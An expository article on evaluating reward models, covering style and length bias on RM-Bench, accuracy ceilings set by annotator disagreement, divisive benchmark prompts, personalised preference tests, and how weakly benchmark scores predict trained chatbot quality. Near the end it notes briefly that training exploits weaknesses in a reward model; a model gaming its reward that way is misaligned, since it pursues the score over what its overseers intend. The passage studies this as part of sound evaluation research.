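RM-Bench has three versions of every response: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. The correct response is in a more elaborate style than the incorrect one in easy comparisons, the same style in normal comparisons, and a less elaborate style in hard comparisons. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three types of comparison.

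| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, English | 92.1% | 85.7% | 71.1% |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 86.5% | 85.4% | 80.0% |
| HelpSteer3, code only | 94.0% | 82.1% | 52.2% |
| Older HelpSteer2 model | 92.2% | 76.8% | 48.0% |

The English and multilingual models are equally good at identifying the correct response when both responses have the same style. The English model gives higher scores to longer, more formatted responses, which makes it more accurate than the multilingual model on easy comparisons and less accurate on hard ones.

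Converting the English model's accuracies to log-odds gives a rough estimate of how much style matters. The log-odds are 2.46 for easy comparisons and 0.90 for hard ones. If the effects of correctness and style add together, correctness contributes the midpoint, 1.68, and style adds or subtracts 0.78, nearly half as much. For the multilingual model, correctness contributes 1.62 and style 0.24, about a seventh as much.

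Length causes most of the English model's problem, lowering its accuracy by about 25 points when a short correct response is paired with a detailed incorrect one. Adding Markdown to the incorrect response has a smaller effect, lowering the English model's accuracy by 7.5 points and the multilingual model's by 4.0 when both responses are detailed. When a short correct response is paired with a long, Markdown-formatted incorrect one, the English model is right only 54.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the multilingual model.

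The multilingual model scores 82.4% on the whole benchmark and the English model scores 79.9%, but the overall score gives equal weight to chat, maths, code and safety. The multilingual model leads by 11 points on chat, which has only 129 of the 1,327 prompts. If every prompt counted equally, its overall lead would shrink from 2.5 points to about 1.

The multilingual data has different prompts, responses and annotators from the English data, so the experiment doesn't show why it made the model less sensitive to style. Nor does the experiment show that people are wrong to want longer responses. In RM-Bench's chat comparisons, the short responses average 40 tokens (words or parts of words) and the detailed incorrect ones more than 400. Someone could reasonably prefer ten times as much information with one mistake in it. RM-Bench counts that preference as an error because it prioritizes correctness.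 This makes sense for a factual question, but it doesn't determine how long an answer should be when both responses are correct.

### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose four annotators judge every comparison. A quarter of the comparisons split 2–2, half split 3–1, and a quarter are unanimous. A reward model that doesn't know who is judging has to give everyone the same answer, so the best it can do is side with the majority. It then matches half of the labels on the even splits, three quarters on the 3–1 splits, and all of them on the unanimous comparisons:

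$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.75 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 1 = 0.75$$

If 75% of annotators prefer the same response in every comparison, no reward model can be expected to match a randomly chosen annotator more than 75% of the time. In general, if a share $p_i$ of annotators prefer the first response in comparison $i$, the highest expected agreement rate is the average of $\max(p_i, 1 - p_i)$ over all comparisons.

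The highest possible score depends on how the benchmark handles disagreement:

| Scoring method | Comparisons kept | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every label | 100% | 75% |
| Every label, without even splits | 75% | 83% |
| Majority label, without even splits | 75% | 100% |
| Unanimous comparisons only | 25% | 100% |

An accuracy of 70% is therefore close to perfect under the first method and mediocre under the last.

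A reward model can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defines agreement as the chance that two different, randomly chosen judges give the same answer to a random question. In the example, two randomly chosen annotators out of the four agree on a third of the even splits, half of the 3–1 splits and all of the unanimous comparisons, or 58% overall. A reward model with 70% accuracy would exceed 58% just by siding with the majority more often than individual annotators do, which doesn't make it a better judge than they are.

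The 75% ceiling is also too high for predicting new people's choices, because some majorities among four annotators arise by chance. If everyone chose at random, four annotators would still produce enough 3–1 and unanimous votes to give an apparent ceiling of 69%, even though no model could predict more than 50% of new choices.

The agreement rate gives a safer limit. Let $x$ be the majority's lead in the whole population, from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote. Two random people agree with probability $(1 + x^2)/2$, while a model that sides with the majority matches a random person with probability $(1 + x)/2$. The average of $x$ can't exceed the square root of the average of $x^2$, so if the overall agreement rate is $A$,

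$$\text{ceiling} \le \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

If two annotators agree 58% of the time, a reward model can correctly predict at most 70% of individual choices, assuming the annotators are a random sample of the people whose choices it is supposed to predict.

Agreement rates suggest that the ceiling matters in practice. In *VisionArena* (2024), which covers chats about images, three experts judged 100 comparisons and agreed with each other 77% of the time, excluding ties. By the formula, no model could match such experts on more than 87% of similar comparisons. Experts and ordinary users agreed 72% of the time. *Chatbot Arena* attributes most of the disagreement between its own two experts to prompts with no right answer, where either response could be better.

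PPE has one vote per comparison, so nobody can use the data to calculate the highest accuracy a model could reach. This makes Skywork's 79.8% hard to interpret. That score is 12 points above GPT-4o's, and a combination of several LLM judges reached only 68.6% in Frick and colleagues' tests. The Skywork model may be much better at predicting votes, but its training data came from more than 40 public sources, and Frick and colleagues warn that test data can leak into training.

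Human votes can still be useful for comparing models when the ceiling is low. Despite the disagreements in VisionArena, the chatbot ranking from users' votes had a correlation of 0.87 with the experts' ranking. Individual mistakes and tastes tend to cancel out over many votes, though a bias that most voters share does not.

### Should benchmarks drop divisive comparisons?

Disagreement among annotators causes the same problem for LLM judges as for reward models. In their study of diverging preferences, Zhang and colleagues tested an LLM judge on comparisons from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and recorded how often it picked a winner instead of declaring a tie.

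| Type of comparison | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging preferences | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner about as often when annotators' preferences diverged as when they agreed. It declared more ties when the two responses were similar in quality, so it could partly detect similarity but not disagreement. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often when preferences diverged, but not when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses.

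When annotators disagree, a judge can still be right to pick a winner, for example if it has to choose and three of four people prefer the same response. The bigger problem is that the judge tends to favour certain kinds of response. When annotators disagreed over whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge favoured compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18% of the time. It also preferred refusals that suggested a solution to ones that only said the chatbot couldn't help. In a separate test on ambiguous prompts, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to those that asked the user what they meant.

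Zhang and colleagues therefore propose removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. They used their rating-distribution model to look for such prompts in WildBench and read the 50 it ranked most divisive. Of these, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the judge preferred the complying response every time. Another eight were ambiguous. A chatbot asked for clarification in six of these and lost in five of the six.

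Removing these prompts would make a benchmark fairer to chatbots that ask sensible questions or refuse cautiously. A benchmark meant to measure ability shouldn't penalize a chatbot for not matching the judge's preferences.

But removing divisive prompts would hide how chatbots behave when people most disagree about what they should do. Two chatbots with opposite policies on refusals could get the same score, and someone choosing between them would not see the difference. Accuracy would rise without any improvement in the models, for the same reason that kappa rises after filtering. The method for finding divisive prompts is also unreliable. At least 21 of the 50 prompts it flagged involved neither refusals nor ambiguity, and it had only modest success at detecting divided comparisons in HelpSteer2.

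A better solution is to leave divisive prompts out of the main accuracy score and report them separately. Benchmark builders could then test whether a reward model predicts how people's preferences split, and show which policy each chatbot follows. This would require several human labels per comparison, which most benchmarks don't have. The proposal from Zhang and colleagues is compatible with this, since they suggest that builders examine the flagged prompts before removing them.

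### Testing accuracy for each person

A reward model that receives information about who is judging can exceed the accuracy ceiling set by annotator disagreement, because it can predict different preferences for different people. Testing it requires labels linked to individual annotators, or at least to simulated users with known preferences.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict the preferences of individual users. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 72.4% on art and entertainment, 75.9% on lifestyle and personal development, and 75.5% on society and culture. The paper concludes that models need training aimed at personal preferences, not just greater capability.

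It also reports near-perfect accuracy for an oracle, so its labels must be much more consistent than most people's choices. Even a personalised model can't predict a real person's choices perfectly, because people contradict themselves. If someone gives the same answer only 68% of the time when asked again, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the formula above gives a ceiling of 80% for predicting that person's choices. A score of 76% would then be close to the best possible on that person's choices, but well below the best possible on this benchmark.

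Results also depend on whether the test uses new people or only new comparisons. The reward model that Raj trained on PRISM predicted 64.0% of choices by 278 people whose data was not used in training. Its accuracy was 68.3% across nearly all participants, most of whom had contributed training data. The lower figure is a better estimate of how well the model would work for a new user.

Accuracy can't measure every kind of personalisation. Raj's correction for how people use the rating scale left accuracy unchanged but improved the probabilities the model assigned to people's choices, reducing the average Bradley–Terry loss by 5.7%. Most of this gain came from a minority of people with unusual rating habits.

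### Do benchmark scores predict better chatbots?

Scores on RewardBench 2 predict how well reward models do at best-of-$n$ selection. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose. The correlation is strong, but the two tasks are very similar, since RewardBench 2 also tests whether a reward model can pick the best of several responses. Most of the seven benchmarks also have right answers, so the result is weak evidence about matters of taste.

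The link was much weaker when the researchers used 17 reward models to train a chatbot with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Poor reward models produced poor chatbots, but reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the chatbot. Results were also worse when the reward model and the chatbot were trained on different prompts. Other benchmarks had the same weakness.

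Frick and colleagues tested the link with human voters. They used nine leading reward models to train nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring response with a lower-ranked one for DPO training. Chatbot Arena visitors then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting chatbots and several without this training.

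The best of the nine new chatbots scored 1216 on the site's scale, compared with 1178 for the original. Four scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. If the site uses the standard Elo scale, the best of the nine would win only about 56% of votes against the worst.

RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with these results. Accuracy on PPE's human votes was the best predictor, with a correlation of up to 0.77. But with only nine reward models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers picked the best predictor from many measures. The test and the final evaluation also used votes from the same site, Chatbot Arena, so both reflect the preferences of its users. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final scores for style, the correlation with human-vote accuracy fell slightly, while the correlation with verified correctness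 didn't change.

Two findings help explain why a reward model with a good score might not produce a good chatbot. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest category predicted the results of training slightly better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because training exploits any weakness in the reward model. And reward models that ranked PPE's 20 chatbots more accurately did not produce better chatbots. Verhoeven and colleagues' models learned to recognise that one chatbot is generally better than another, but that doesn't help when every response comes from the same chatbot.

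Other evidence is mixed. Liu and colleagues report that RM-Bench scores correlate strongly with the performance of chatbots trained with PPO. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with chatbot performance, and that reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different chatbots. Raj cites a study of personalised preferences by Rezk and colleagues, in which the rank correlation between accuracy and chatbot performance was between 0.08 and 0.31. At those values, the more accurate of two reward models would produce the better chatbot only 54% to 65% of the time.

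In the HelpSteer3 experiments, the multilingual reward model had the highest RM-Bench score of the three tested, but the chatbot trained with it came last on Arena Hard, WildBench and MT-Bench. All three chatbot tests use LLM judges, so the judges' length bias may explain part of the reversal.

Accuracy also ignores the size of the score gaps, which affects reinforcement learning. In one PPO experiment, Raj found that training with the uncorrected scores collapsed once the chatbot had moved far enough from its starting point, while training with the corrected scores did not. The two sets of scores would have almost the same accuracy on a benchmark.

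For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a leaderboard's top reward model to the same base model as their chatbot, rather than download the top model itself.
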